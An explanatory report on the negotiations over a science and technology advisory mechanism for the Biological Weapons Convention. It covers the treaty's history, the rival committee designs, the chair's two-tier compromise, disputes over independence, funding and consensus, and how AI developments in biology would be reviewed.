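# The Proposed Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism of the Biological Weapons Convention

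## Why the convention has no standing scientific advice, and what was decided in 2022

The science and technology advisory mechanism is a proposed body that the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been negotiating since 2023. It would study new developments in biology and related fields, including artificial intelligence, and advise governments on what they mean for the treaty, which bans biological weapons. A Working Group open to every member state is drafting the design, and any single member can block the result. The group's penultimate session closed on 21 August 2026 with only a brief procedural report, according to *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) by Richard Guthrie, who regularly reports on the treaty's meetings. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

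### What the convention bans

States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had outlawed only the use of biological weapons. The convention banned making and keeping them, and was the first multilateral treaty to do so for a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 states parties (the countries bound by it), according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) overview page, *Biological Weapons Convention*.

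The convention has only fifteen articles and does not list forbidden germs. Under Article I, each state undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Whether an activity is allowed therefore depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but holding far more than any vaccine work could explain breaks the treaty. Because the article applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", it also covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972. States parties confirmed that reading in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011), which applies Article I to artificially created or altered agents and to all relevant scientific and technological developments, in the life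 sciences and outside them.

So new science does not open a legal gap in the ban, at least on paper. But advances could still make biological weapons look more useful to a government, weaken export controls, or improve the detection of outbreaks, as Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) point out in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

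Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, report that researchers in Switzerland were working with a reconstructed copy of the COVID-19 virus 33 days after its genetic data appeared in a public database. Controls on the shipment of samples do little against someone who can build a virus from its genetic data. But they note that the danger only becomes real once building a pathogen is easier than getting hold of a natural one, or if the attacker wants to alter it. Whether a technology has reached that point is a technical question that diplomats are poorly placed to answer.

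Article XII of the convention provides for a conference to review how the treaty is working, and requires that review to take into account "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". It does not assign anyone to identify these developments or judge their importance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has its own organization, and Article VIII requires the member states to direct the head of that organization to establish a Scientific Advisory Board. The biological treaty has no organization and no system for verifying that states comply.

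### Who takes decisions, and how

The Review Conference makes the main decisions, and states parties have resolved to hold one at least every five years. Each conference works towards a single final document. As CBW Events explained before the 2022 conference, this means that no issue is considered in isolation, and somebody has to assemble a balanced package in which enough governments find something they want.

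Between Review Conferences, states parties hold an annual Meeting of States Parties, which lasts three days in each year from 2023 to 2026. It manages the programme of meetings and the budget, but it is disputed whether it could also create a new body. A small secretariat within the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Implementation Support Unit, organizes the meetings and compiles the information that governments submit. States parties created the unit in 2006 and must periodically renew its mandate, which now runs to 2027.

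Three regional groups share the chairs and other offices: the Non-Aligned Movement group (the largest, made up mostly of developing countries), the Western Group and the Eastern European Group. In 2022 Russia left the Eastern European Group for the purposes of the convention and declared a regional group with itself as the only member.

All these meetings work by consensus, meaning that a text passes only if no state party objects. Guthrie's *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023) describes how this worked on the last day of the 2022 conference. The president asked whether delegations could accept the draft declaration and the article-by-article review of the treaty. The room was silent for many minutes, apart from a few requests for clarification, until Russia indicated that it could not agree. By the afternoon the president had dropped both from the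 document. Guthrie called this "consensus by deletion". The advisory mechanism came out of what Guthrie called "consensus by deferral", in which the conference passes whatever it cannot settle to a later meeting.

### Forty years of reviewing science without a reviewer

For decades the Review Conference reviewed scientific and technological developments itself. According to lecture notes from the University of Bradford (2024), states parties sent in contributions, which went into a background document that the conference considered. The quality of the review depended on which states contributed, and for the 1996 conference the contributions ranged from a single sentence to several pages.

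Revill and colleagues trace proposals to address this weakness back to the first Review Conference in 1980, when Argentina suggested a system of periodic evaluation. In 1986 the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany proposed a group of scientific experts. The European Union asked for a scientific advisory panel in 2001, and twelve Latin American states asked for a flexible follow-up mechanism in 2006. Support for the general idea has come from different political camps, which makes the long failure to act on it more striking.

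The convention came closest to having scientific advisers in 2001, as part of a broader protocol to strengthen the treaty. A special conference in 1994 had set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which drafted the protocol. The United Nations (1999) draft contained articles on declarations, measures to ensure compliance, technical cooperation and a new organization. A later version, the composite text of April 2001, also provided for scientific advice, according to a footnote in the Russian Federation's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2016).

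States still disagreed about export controls and how far on-site visits should go, and a number of non-aligned countries objected to how the composite text had been put together. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that the protocol "will not improve our ability to verify BWC compliance", would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). These objections did not concern scientific advice, but the advisers were to belong to the new organization, so the plan for them ended when the protocol failed. The Ad Hoc Group's mandate formally remains in force, and the 2022 decisions expressly leave it untouched.

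After 2001, states parties settled for yearly meetings on selected topics. Science got a regular place in these meetings only after Australia, Japan and New Zealand submitted their *Proposal for the annual review of advances in science and technology* (2011) to the Seventh Review Conference. That December, the conference made the review of science and technology a standing agenda item for 2012 to 2015 at both the annual Meeting of Experts and Meeting of States Parties. The two meetings together lasted ten days a year and also covered two other standing items, a fourth topic that changed every two years, and routine business. Russia's 2016 paper put the time left for science at about 4.5 hours a year.

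The United Nations' *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2013) is a fair sample of the results. States parties listed advances with potential benefits, such as faster vaccine production, cheap diagnostic devices and genetic comparisons that could help investigators of an alleged attack. They agreed that some of the work under review could also be used to make pathogens more transmissible or more resistant to drugs, and they "noted the value of" promoting access, sharing information about oversight and continuing the discussion. The list is sensible, but it is much less useful to an official who needs to know which of these risks is close, how large it is and what to do about it. Some participants seem to have felt the same. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States titled their paper for that meeting *Getting past yes: moving from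 consensus text to effective action*.

Lack of time was only part of the trouble. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, drew up a list of complaints in 2016 that Revill and colleagues reproduce:

- The conference fixed the topics for five years in advance, in a field that moves faster than that.
- Non-specialists and policy arguments took up too much of the discussion.
- Invited experts described their research without getting to what it meant for the convention.
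- Material from side events and informal sessions rarely reached the formal record.
- States that raised specific questions did not get answers.

Many proposals followed in the same year, including papers from Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States, Spain and Iran, and Russia's plan for a standing scientific committee. The Eighth Review Conference in 2016 adopted none of them. It agreed to hold annual meetings, the first in December 2017, where states would decide what the later meetings should cover.

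The 2017 meeting did give science more time than the earlier 4.5 hours. From 2018, all states parties could attend a dedicated two-day expert meeting on science and technology each year. The first had genome editing as its special topic. The United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on review of developments* (2019) records that 96 delegations took part and three independent experts gave presentations as guests. The discussion ranged from gene drives to the convergence of artificial intelligence with biotechnology.

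The formal report records who spoke and notes that "various views were expressed". The chair summarized the substance in a paper written on his own responsibility, and the meeting put on record that this paper "had not been agreed and had no status". According to the summary, there was broad support for a systematic review process and a fair amount of agreement that it should have wide expertise, geographical diversity, protection from political influence and adequate funding. Some states replied that there was no consensus and questioned whether the convention needed another mechanism. One state party then tried to have the meeting recommend a scientific advisory committee. Some delegations declined on procedural grounds and others disliked the wording, and the proposal went into the chair's summary instead.

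More meeting time had therefore resolved the complaint about hours but not the larger problem. Government delegations that need consensus for every conclusion will struggle to produce a scientific assessment, however many days they meet. The 2022 Review Conference later expressed regret that, across the whole series of expert meetings, states had reached no consensus on their deliberations or on any possible outcomes.

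In a survey that Revill and colleagues published in 2021, 39 of the 42 states parties that replied called a science review mechanism "essential" or "important". The convention had 183 states parties at the time, and those that cared about the subject were presumably more likely to answer. Revill and colleagues warn against treating the figures as representative. The other three respondents saw no justification for such a mechanism while the convention had no verification, or before it had an institution for Article X, the provision on exchanging biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Both objections would delay scientific advice until something else was in place rather than reject it outright, and under the consensus rule a handful of states can insist on that order.

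### The decisions of 2022

The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) contains the text that remained after the last day, and four paragraphs in its second part have governed the process since.

Paragraph 8 creates the Working Group on the strengthening of the convention, open to all states parties. Its task is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" under seven headings:

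- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII, which covers help for a state exposed to danger by a violation
- organizational, institutional and financial arrangements

Two further paragraphs call for specific mechanisms. In paragraph 18 the conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to support international cooperation and assistance under Article X (the cooperation mechanism). Paragraph 19 uses the same wording for a mechanism to review and assess relevant scientific and technological developments and to provide states parties with advice (the advisory mechanism), in addition to the general heading on science elsewhere in the mandate. The Working Group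 is to make "appropriate recommendations" so that both mechanisms can be established.

A decision to develop a mechanism "with a view to establishing" it is much weaker than a decision to establish it. Paragraph 18 describes the cooperation mechanism as "open to all States Parties", but paragraph 19, on the advisory mechanism, does not include this phrase, which leaves open the possibility of an advisory body with limited membership. The text also does not specify the body's size, how its experts would be selected, its working methods or its cost. In CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Guthrie called the lack of substance on these two mechanisms perhaps the most significant omission from the document. He also wondered whether the Working Group would run into the same disagreements that the conference had failed to resolve.

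The Working Group was given fifteen meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026 and asked to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. Under paragraph 16, it must adopt its final report by consensus. The report then goes to the Tenth Review Conference, due no later than 2027, or to an earlier special conference if states parties ask for one, and that conference decides on any further action. A state that opposes the advisory mechanism therefore has two opportunities to stop it, first in the Working Group and then at the conference.

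## Who would give the advice: the rival proposals and the two-tier compromise

The 2022 decision left open who would sit on the advisory mechanism. Governments had by then proposed two designs, a committee of about 20 scientists and an open process in which every state party could name an expert. The Working Group chair's draft combines the two, and most remaining arguments about membership concern the smaller body.

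### A small committee or an open meeting

In a 2021 study, Revill and colleagues examined 20 scientific advisory bodies in other fields and interviewed 19 people with experience of such work. The European Union relies on seven chief scientific advisers with a staff of 20, while the climate convention's advisory body is open to every member state. Small groups cost less and are easier to run, and members who serve for several years get to know the policy that their advice has to fit. In an open meeting, each government sends whomever it likes, and one interviewee warned that this "can look like a political endeavour". The convention's own experience also supports using a small group, since its expert meetings were open to all states parties and never agreed on any outcome.

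One argument for an open body is that the subject is too broad for a small committee. Revill and colleagues counted 113 countries whose researchers published on biotechnology in 2018, up from 31 in 1990, and they doubt that even 25 people could cover every relevant field. A small committee can partly get around this by inviting guests or setting up temporary working groups, each with a few experts on one specific question. But this would not satisfy a government that objects to being left out. One government replied to the survey, "All states parties have the right to participate in any discussion under the convention". Scientists from poorer countries would also gain contacts and knowledge by attending an open body's meetings.

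A small committee does not guarantee independence either. Katie Smallwood's doctoral research on the equivalent board for chemical weapons, cited by Revill and colleagues, found that some members kept very close relationships with their national delegations.

In the survey, 23 governments preferred limited participation and 12 preferred some kind of open body. Many of the first group wanted between 10 and 30 members. The majority's preference does little to settle the question, because any single state can block the result.

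The split also cut across the usual alliances. Russia asked for a committee of 20 members in 2016, and Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden asked for one of 21 in 2019. The United States and the United Kingdom wanted every state party to be able to nominate technical experts, as did Finland, Norway and Sweden in a joint 2016 paper. Sweden backed both designs within three years, which suggests that at least some governments cared more about creating a body than about its exact design.

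The Non-Aligned Movement group leaned towards open formats early on. In 2006 it proposed annual meetings of government experts and states parties that would consider advances in the life sciences along with other subjects. Its members also want a science body to do more than warn about weapons. Of the 17 that answered the relevant survey question, 16 thought it important or essential for the mechanism to address international cooperation, compared with 7 of 16 in the Western Group. A committee with that task would need people who know what laboratories in developing countries lack, which strengthens the case for wide membership.

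### Russia's committee of 2016

The Russian Federation proposed a Scientific Advisory Committee and supplied draft rules of procedure for it. The committee would have run from 2017 to 2021, with a review at the end, and provisionally had 20 seats. Russia cited the General Committee, a 20-seat body at the convention's meetings, where the Non-Aligned Movement group holds ten seats, the Western Group six and the Eastern European Group four, but it left each group's share of seats on the proposed committee blank.

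Each regional group would choose its members by consensus for a five-year term and fill vacancies the same way. The members would be "eminent persons" from research institutes, universities, biotechnology companies, and defence and military organizations, and would serve in a personal capacity. States parties would pay for one session a year. Any further sessions would have to be held at no additional cost to them, though donors could contribute to a trust fund. The committee would adopt its reports by consensus, and if members could not agree on conclusions, the report would record the minority views.

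Under this last rule, a single dissenting scientist could add an objection to the report without necessarily blocking it, whereas a single objection is enough to block a diplomatic consensus. The appointment procedure had no similar provision. The committee could begin work only after all three regional groups had made their appointments, so one government could have delayed the whole body by blocking agreement within its group. Russia, which sponsored the formula, left the Eastern European Group in 2022 and under the 2016 text would now have no group through which to appoint anyone.

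Russia suggested that a representative of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, might help to assemble the right mix of expertise. It cited Switzerland's neutrality, its role as host of the convention's meetings and the laboratory's professional standing. The laboratory also runs the Spiez Convergence conferences, where scientists and arms control specialists discuss how advances in chemistry and biology affect the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Switzerland itself submitted two papers on the science review in 2016, the second of them about the composition of a review body, and another in 2017, *Need to Establish a BWC Science and Technology Review Process*.

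Ten years later, Russia is negotiating on the chair's text instead of its own. Its statements on 18 August 2026, in the transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, show a strong preference for government control. Russia argued that the state that nominates an expert is responsible for that person, and that the Review Conference is the proper place to consider the mechanism's advice.

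### What the chemical weapons board can and cannot teach

Russia drew on the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The board began in 1997 with 20 members. In 2004 member states raised the number to 25 to widen its geographical representation and expertise. According to UNIDIR (2026), which reported on an expert discussion held alongside the August session, board members serve in a personal capacity on rotating terms, with an informal balance of regions and of men and women.

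The board answers to the organization's Director-General, who appoints its members from among states' nominees. The Director-General typically sets the board's questions and passes its advice to the member states, though the board has often proposed its own topics.

The Biological Weapons Convention could easily copy the board's size, the personal status of its members and its use of temporary working groups, but it has no office like that of the Director-General. The Director-General can appoint a chemist, replace one who falls ill and reword an unclear question without calling a meeting. Under the biological treaty, states parties have to divide those tasks among the Review Conference, the annual Meeting of States Parties, the mechanism's own chair and the Implementation Support Unit. Much of the long argument over procedure comes from the lack of such an office, and would have arisen whichever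 model governments had picked.

### How the chair's draft combines the two

The chair chose a hybrid, which Revill and colleagues had listed as a third option beside the closed and open models. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which he circulated on 1 October 2025, provides for two standing bodies under one chairperson and two vice-chairpersons. The table gives the main features of the two bodies, including points that delegations agreed in 2026.

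| | Review Group | Reporting Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One expert from each state party that nominates one | Up to 25 |
| Who chooses them | Their own governments | The Review Conference, from governments' nominees |
| Term | Three years, renewable once | Length left blank in October 2025; no more than two terms in a row |
| Formal meetings each year | One, of four days | Two, of three days each |
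| Who pays for the experts | No shared funding in the October 2025 draft | All states parties, through their compulsory contributions |

The Review Group's experts would first carry out a general review of the assigned topics and pass it to the Reporting Committee, which would study the same topics and write findings and recommendations. Both bodies would adopt their texts by consensus but could include differing and minority views.

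The Reporting Committee closely resembles the committee Russia proposed in 2016. The description of suitable members, including the phrase "eminent persons" and the mention of military organizations, repeats the Russian paper almost word for word. The Review Group meets the demand that every state have a seat, which the United States and the United Kingdom supported in 2016 and some states regard as a matter of principle.

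The two-tier compromise would duplicate work, because the Reporting Committee would go over the same ground as the Review Group before it. The Review Group could also have as many as 189 members, with four days to agree on a text. The provision for minority views should make that easier. Speakers at the UNIDIR discussion considered openly recorded dissent a legitimate outcome, and often a more useful one. Still, if experts in the Review Group behave like delegates, the Reporting Committee will receive a list of national positions and have to start again.

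The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific organizations worldwide, recommended a dedicated advisory body that would assess emerging trends systematically and give continuous advice. Ten formal meeting days a year, divided between two groups, is little time for continuous advice, so much will depend on what members and staff do between meetings.

The rank of the two bodies is also in dispute. On 18 August Iran proposed that the Reporting Committee submit its consolidated report to the Review Group, which would then send its own advice to the Review Conference. The small committee would then only draft material for the larger group. Germany pointed out that if the committee meets after the Review Group and shortly before the conference, the group may have no chance to consider the report.

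### Choosing the 25

Delegations settled on "up to 25" members in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). The method of appointment took longer. A proposal that also gained support in February would have the mechanism's chair compile a list from governments' nominations, in consultation with states parties. The Review Conference would then adopt the list as a package, so it would not have to debate each member separately. But Guthrie noted in that report that the chair would have to be in office before the conference that creates the mechanism. He thought there was a strong case for a one-off arrangement to get the mechanism started.

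It also remains unclear whether committee members must come from the Review Group. One clause of the October 2025 draft requires this, while another lets each state put forward one or more qualified experts and doesn't mention the group. On the morning of 21 August 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the United States proposed specifying that replacements for departing committee members would come from the Review Group. Russia answered that they could be experts who had never sat on it. The United States withdrew its amendment but said it would need to look again at the related text.

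The wording affects who can serve on the committee. If members must come from the Review Group, each government can offer only the one person it has already sent there, even if it has three excellent virologists. If members can come from outside the group, the committee may include people who took no part in the review they are supposed to build on.

Delegations had already disagreed in February about how to replace experts. Some wanted the state concerned to name a successor. Many others disliked this because it made the expert look like a government representative, and preferred to leave the choice to the mechanism's chair. On 21 August, delegations provisionally agreed instead that states parties would pick someone from a list of replacement candidates after the Implementation Support Unit announced the vacancy. They would meet informally, possibly online, to avoid the cost of an official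 meeting.

### Geography and gender

At most 25 of the 189 states parties can have a national on the Reporting Committee at any one time, so the wording on balance matters a great deal to countries that expect to be left out. The October 2025 draft called for an equitable geographical spread and gender balance. By February the United States wanted to remove every reference to either.

On 18 August delegations discussed several bracketed phrases. Niger objected to "with due reflection of" equitable geographical distribution because it committed states only to a best effort. It proposed "reflecting equitable geographical representation", which would require a result. Cuba, South Africa, Panama, Algeria, Thailand, Iran and China supported the change to "representation". On gender, most speakers wanted the phrase "gender balance", while Russia and Iran preferred "equal opportunities for participation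 of men and women" and China could accept either. The United States wanted none of the bracketed language. When the chair asked whether it could join a consensus, it replied, "regrettably, we cannot". It was the only delegation to refuse (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

Pakistan, which was coordinating the small-group talks on science, brought softer wording to the last meeting on 21 August. The United Nations transcript shows that this time the objections came from states that found the wording too weak. Spain said that "gender balance" had already been a concession and that it would not dilute the phrase further. Panama said that deleting the bracketed references was unacceptable. Uganda, which has frequent disease outbreaks, said it would be "shocked" if meetings about problems that affect it went ahead without such representation. Cuba and Togo also wanted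 stronger wording. Pakistan had not asked for agreement that day, and the paragraph stayed open.

Neither phrase would reserve a seat for anyone. Fixed regional shares, like those of the General Committee, would give firmer guarantees but limit the choice of specialists. The chemical weapons board relies on an informal balance, but it has a Director-General to maintain that balance. Governments that doubt the goodwill of a consensus conference have reason to want the principle in writing.

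### Independence and conflicts of interest

Everyone accepts that the experts should serve as individuals. Since governments nominate them, the argument is about what else is needed to ensure that they do. The October 2025 draft had fairly strong safeguards. Members would disclose any conflict of interest to the mechanism's chair, who could ask them to stay out of a particular matter. States parties and fellow members could report a suspected conflict. Meetings would be closed, and the chair and vice-chairs could suspend or dismiss a member who broke the code of conduct.

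By August 2026 the paragraph under discussion only asked members to declare conflicts of interest to the Implementation Support Unit, including anything that might make them appear biased. Germany recalled that earlier versions had dealt with the consequences, but that this language had been dropped during the negotiations. The chair of the Working Group, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, repeatedly raised this gap. He asked whether the scientist or the country that nominated them would be to blame if a scientist concealed shares in a biotechnology company.

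Russia wanted to drop the paragraph. It said it had no such practice at home, that a state party's nomination was a sufficient guarantee, and that others could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. India shared some of the worry about politicization and suggested a voluntary statement made in good faith. Panama replied that this could undermine the mechanism. France proposed that experts submit their statements before appointment, so that governments could reconsider a choice, and Peru wanted the duty to last throughout the term. The United Kingdom suggested reviewing the membership of anyone who filed an inaccurate statement.

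Canada and the United States tried to ease the dispute by saying that such declarations are routine in science and do not disqualify anyone. A person who has worked in industry may be exactly the person the committee needs, provided that readers of the advice know about that work.

Poland had the most useful evidence. The chemical weapons board has a similar rule, and even invites members to report a colleague's possible conflict of interest. Poland's delegate, who spoke from previous experience, had never seen a state abuse the rule to attack a member's impartiality. A state might still do so under the biological treaty, where distrust is greater, but this is better evidence than Russia offered for its fear. On the missing penalty, Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, observed that experts take these forms seriously because they can lose future posts and funding over a false one.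 That risk is a stronger restraint on scientists with an international career to protect than on those whose careers depend on the nominating government.

The paragraph was still unresolved after the discussion on 18 August. Guthrie had remarked in February that many delegates who spoke about independence clearly had no direct experience of scientific advice. Diplomats change posts every few years, and only a handful of those in the room had gone through the briefings before the 2022 conference.

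### Staff and money

The October 2025 draft would add three full-time posts to the Implementation Support Unit for the advisory mechanism, funded by compulsory contributions from all states parties. In February 2026, delegations agreed on the paragraph about expanding the unit but left the staff numbers blank until the rest of the package was clear (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). At the same session, they agreed to fund the Reporting Committee's experts from the compulsory contributions. Temporary working groups could draw on both compulsory and voluntary contributions.

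Shared funding for committee members supports independence as well as fairness, because experts do not have to ask a ministry to pay their air fare. The October draft included no similar commitment for the Review Group. It allowed the group's experts to take part online, but in August delegations accepted a Russian text under which both bodies meet in person in Geneva. Only the Reporting Committee got an explicit right to hold additional informal meetings online.

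So the Review Group, which is meant to include everyone, may be the harder of the two bodies for a poor country to attend. Donors could pay for experts from these countries to take part. For the August session, Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union paid for 33 experts from developing countries to come to Geneva. Without similar funding every year, many Review Group seats are likely to stay empty.

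## What the mechanism would study, including AI, and how its findings would reach governments

The advisory mechanism would have no power to decide policy, and the BWC Working Group draft of October 2025 makes this explicit. Its experts would follow science and technology, work out what new developments mean for the convention, and tell states parties. The draft names five areas for advice:

- developments that pose a significant risk of misuse
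- developments that could strengthen the convention
- national and international governance of science
- education and voluntary codes of conduct for scientists
- new findings that countries could use to build up their own capacities

A sixth item covers any other relevant development, so the list excludes very little.

Under the draft as it stood by August 2026, the experts would also "identify" and "prioritize" developments. This would improve on the convention's earlier reviews, which listed advances without ranking them. In the version under discussion on 17 August, the experts would report to states parties "including upon their request", but the word "including" was still in dispute. Without it, the sentence could mean that the experts may report only when governments ask. Germany wanted to keep the word, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning's meeting.

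### Where artificial intelligence comes in

The October 2025 draft does not mention artificial intelligence. Its separate recommendations to governments refer to "emerging and converging technologies", meaning fields that increasingly merge, such as biology and computing. The mechanism's own remit is just as general, so, like Article I, it does not need amending when a new technology appears. AI clearly falls within the remit, but the draft does not guarantee that anyone will study it, because someone has to propose the topic and the other governments have to not block it.

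Ambassador Meyer, the Working Group's chair, cited AI as a reason the negotiations matter. Opening the August session, he pointed to scientific advances since the previous session in February, including reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses "not previously seen in nature". In his view, combining AI and biology creates new security problems and new opportunities for science and medicine. He warned of a gap between what the technology can do and governments' ability to understand it, govern it and prevent its misuse.

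His example concerned biological design tools, which are AI models that propose new genetic sequences or proteins. General-purpose AI models raise a different concern, because they may help people who lack laboratory experience. On 20 August, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave a briefing on this concern, together with Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The announcement on UNODA's page for the session said that the most advanced AI was "beginning to lower the tacit-knowledge and planning barriers" to misuse. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that scientists usually learn in the laboratory and seldom write down.

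That sentence comes from an event notice and is not backed by measurements. The organizer, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, also promised to cover what current systems cannot do and what the evidence does not yet support. Neither a newly designed virus nor better advice from a chatbot shows by itself that someone could make a weapon. The comparison with natural pathogens that Brackmann and colleagues called for applies here too. To make it, governments need experts on the AI models and on the laboratory work to meet for longer than the 45 minutes set aside for the briefing. Developers know their own systems best, but they also have an interest in how governments see them.

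AI came up at other side events that week. UNODA and the organization AI Safety Asia ran a simulated outbreak for diplomats, and the United States and Germany held a discussion of how AI could help governments implement the convention. Another event dealt with mirror biology, the study of molecules and possibly whole organisms built as mirror images of natural ones. Its organizers suggested that a future science review mechanism could track the field. Delegates can already hear from good specialists at these events, but attendance is optional and nobody has to turn the talks into advice. The mechanism would give the same specialists a question and require a written answer.

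### From a theme to a report

The latest text is the seventh revision of the draft report (BWC/WG/9/CRP.1/Rev.7). The Implementation Support Unit circulated it on 27 August 2026 with all the edits from that month's session, according to CBW Events. The basic procedure dates from October 2025, though delegations changed several steps in 2026.

Under the October draft, the Review Conference or a special conference sets broad themes. States parties and the mechanism itself can propose specific topics, and the annual Meeting of States Parties may assign topics within a theme. The August text no longer mentions that meeting in this passage. The Review Group discusses the topics that the Review Conference assigns, plus any others that states parties approve. On 17 August the words "through written silence procedure" were still in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Under a silence procedure,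 a written proposal passes unless a government objects before the deadline. Russia wanted to keep the phrase. Delegations provisionally agreed on the paragraph on 21 August, according to that day's United Nations transcript.

It helps that the experts can propose topics, because a group that could only answer set questions would have no good way to tell governments that they had asked the wrong one. Richard Guthrie noted in his February reports for CBW Events that how officials phrase a question can strongly influence the advice they get. The experts may also know background that the officials do not.

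The October draft schedules the Review Group's four-day meeting within 90 days of the Meeting of States Parties, usually held in December, so the group would normally meet by mid-March. Members would receive the provisional agenda at least 30 days ahead and could add items within the mandate. A state party without an expert in the group could send an observer and submit written views.

The Reporting Committee takes up the group's review in its two three-day meetings later in the year. Six days is little time for 25 people to write a technical report, so they will probably do most of the drafting by email and in informal online meetings.

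For questions that need more than that, the October draft provides for temporary working groups of no more than 15 members, who may come from outside the mechanism. The committee recommends a group, and the mechanism's chair proposes it to states parties. The group can be formed once it has passed a silence procedure and there is enough money. Its members are then approved through a second silence procedure. The group works to a deadline, and its chair can invite further specialists from universities and industry.

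In February 2026 delegations disagreed about who should be able to create these groups. Some wanted only the Review Conference or the Meeting of States Parties to do it. Others objected that waiting for a conference every five years would leave the mechanism unable to respond to events. The silence procedure avoids the wait, but delegates asked who would then decide on funding. They agreed on 60 days' notice before a new group meets, though its members can shorten that period. An earlier proposal had allowed "emergency" meetings, but that would have led to arguments over what counts as an emergency. On 20 August delegations provisionally agreed on the paragraph about creating the groups, after adding that they "may be established for a specific time".

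### An illustration: AI tools for biological design

Suppose governments want to know whether AI design tools have made it easier to build a dangerous pathogen than to obtain one from nature. This hypothetical example follows the October 2025 procedure with the changes delegations made in 2026, and assumes that the two silence procedures for temporary working groups remain.

| Step | Formal expert meeting days | What one objection could do |
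|---|---|---|
| The Review Conference adopts "converging technologies" as a theme | None | A government could block the theme |
| States parties add the question about design tools | None | A government could block the topic |
| The Review Group writes a first review | 4 | An expert could hold up the text, or record a different view in it |
| The Reporting Committee writes findings and recommendations | 6 | An expert could do the same |
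| States parties create a temporary working group on design tools | None | A government could block the group |
| States parties approve the group's members | None | A government could block the list |
| The Review Conference decides what to do about the advice | None | A government could block any joint decision |

The two standing bodies would spend ten formal days a year on all their topics, including this question, and the temporary working group would hold its own meetings in addition. A single government could stop the process at five points, or four if the Review Conference assigned the question, because the topic would then not need separate approval by silence procedure. If a government blocked the working group, the standing bodies could continue the study, but without the outside specialists most needed for this question.

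The whole mechanism would also come up for renewal. In February some delegates wanted it to continue until a Review Conference decided to end it, while others wanted it to end unless each conference renewed it. Under the text that delegations provisionally agreed on 18 August, the conference would "decide on the renewal of its mandate". If that decision requires consensus, one government could end the mechanism after five years by blocking renewal.

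Even without objections, the process is slow. Under the October timetable, a question assigned in December would lead to a report about a year later, and a temporary working group might well take longer. The advances that Meyer mentioned in August had appeared within six months. He also warned that the draft describes the mechanism in its final form. Without interim arrangements, states parties could adopt the mechanism in 2027 and then have to wait until the next Review Conference, in 2032, for it to start.

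### Consensus and minority views

The October rule requires experts to adopt their texts by consensus but lets them include minority views. If the experts on design tools disagree, they can write that most of them consider the danger remote and three do not. They then need consensus only on whether the report describes the disagreement correctly. A member could still refuse to adopt the text, but this would be harder to justify than an ordinary objection because the text already includes that member's view.

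In February, some delegations called for the experts to report by consensus. Many of them accepted that a consensus report could set out all the diverging views. Meyer was among those who recognized that a scientific judgement differs from a political one. The case for consensus is that governments are more likely to trust advice that nobody on the panel rejects, and some delegations regard consensus as the foundation of multilateral work. Critics replied that consensus in practice gives each state a veto, and they worried that detailed reporting rules would hinder the experts.

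A report that hides disagreement would be less useful to a government deciding how to regulate AI tools, though the supporters of consensus have a point about trust. If the experts had to agree on every finding, they would probably settle for wording vague enough for all of them to sign. The October formula avoids much of this problem, as long as members use it in good faith.

The argument extends to other decisions within the mechanism. In August, brackets remained around the words "by consensus" in the paragraphs on appointing its chair and vice-chairs and on changing how it works. Russia called the phrase critically important, and also wanted the text to let a chair serve for more than one year without reappointment. On 17 August, Meyer postponed the issue of consensus until after the easier paragraphs. The October draft kept the previous chair and vice-chairs in office until successors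 were appointed, so a deadlock would not leave the mechanism without leaders.

### What the annual meeting may decide

Meyer set aside a second issue that morning, the role of the Meeting of States Parties. Everyone in the Working Group accepts that the annual meeting will continue, but they disagree about whether it may make substantive decisions or only the Review Conference may.

Under the October draft, the annual meeting would assign topics, manage the mechanism's budget and organization, appoint the chair and vice-chairs in most years, receive the reports, and share with the Review Conference the power to amend the mechanism's regulations. The practical case for this is strong, because the work could otherwise stall for five years if the Review Conference failed to agree on something the mechanism needs, such as a list of topics. The 2016 Review Conference set a precedent by leaving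 the programme of work to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one.

Opponents want these powers to stay with the Review Conference, which has the clearest authority to review the treaty. If an annual meeting had wider powers, a government worried about new obligations would also have to be present and ready to object more often. The risk seems modest, because decisions would still require consensus and the government could block any it opposed. The risk may be greater for small delegations, several of which have only one person available for most of the session.

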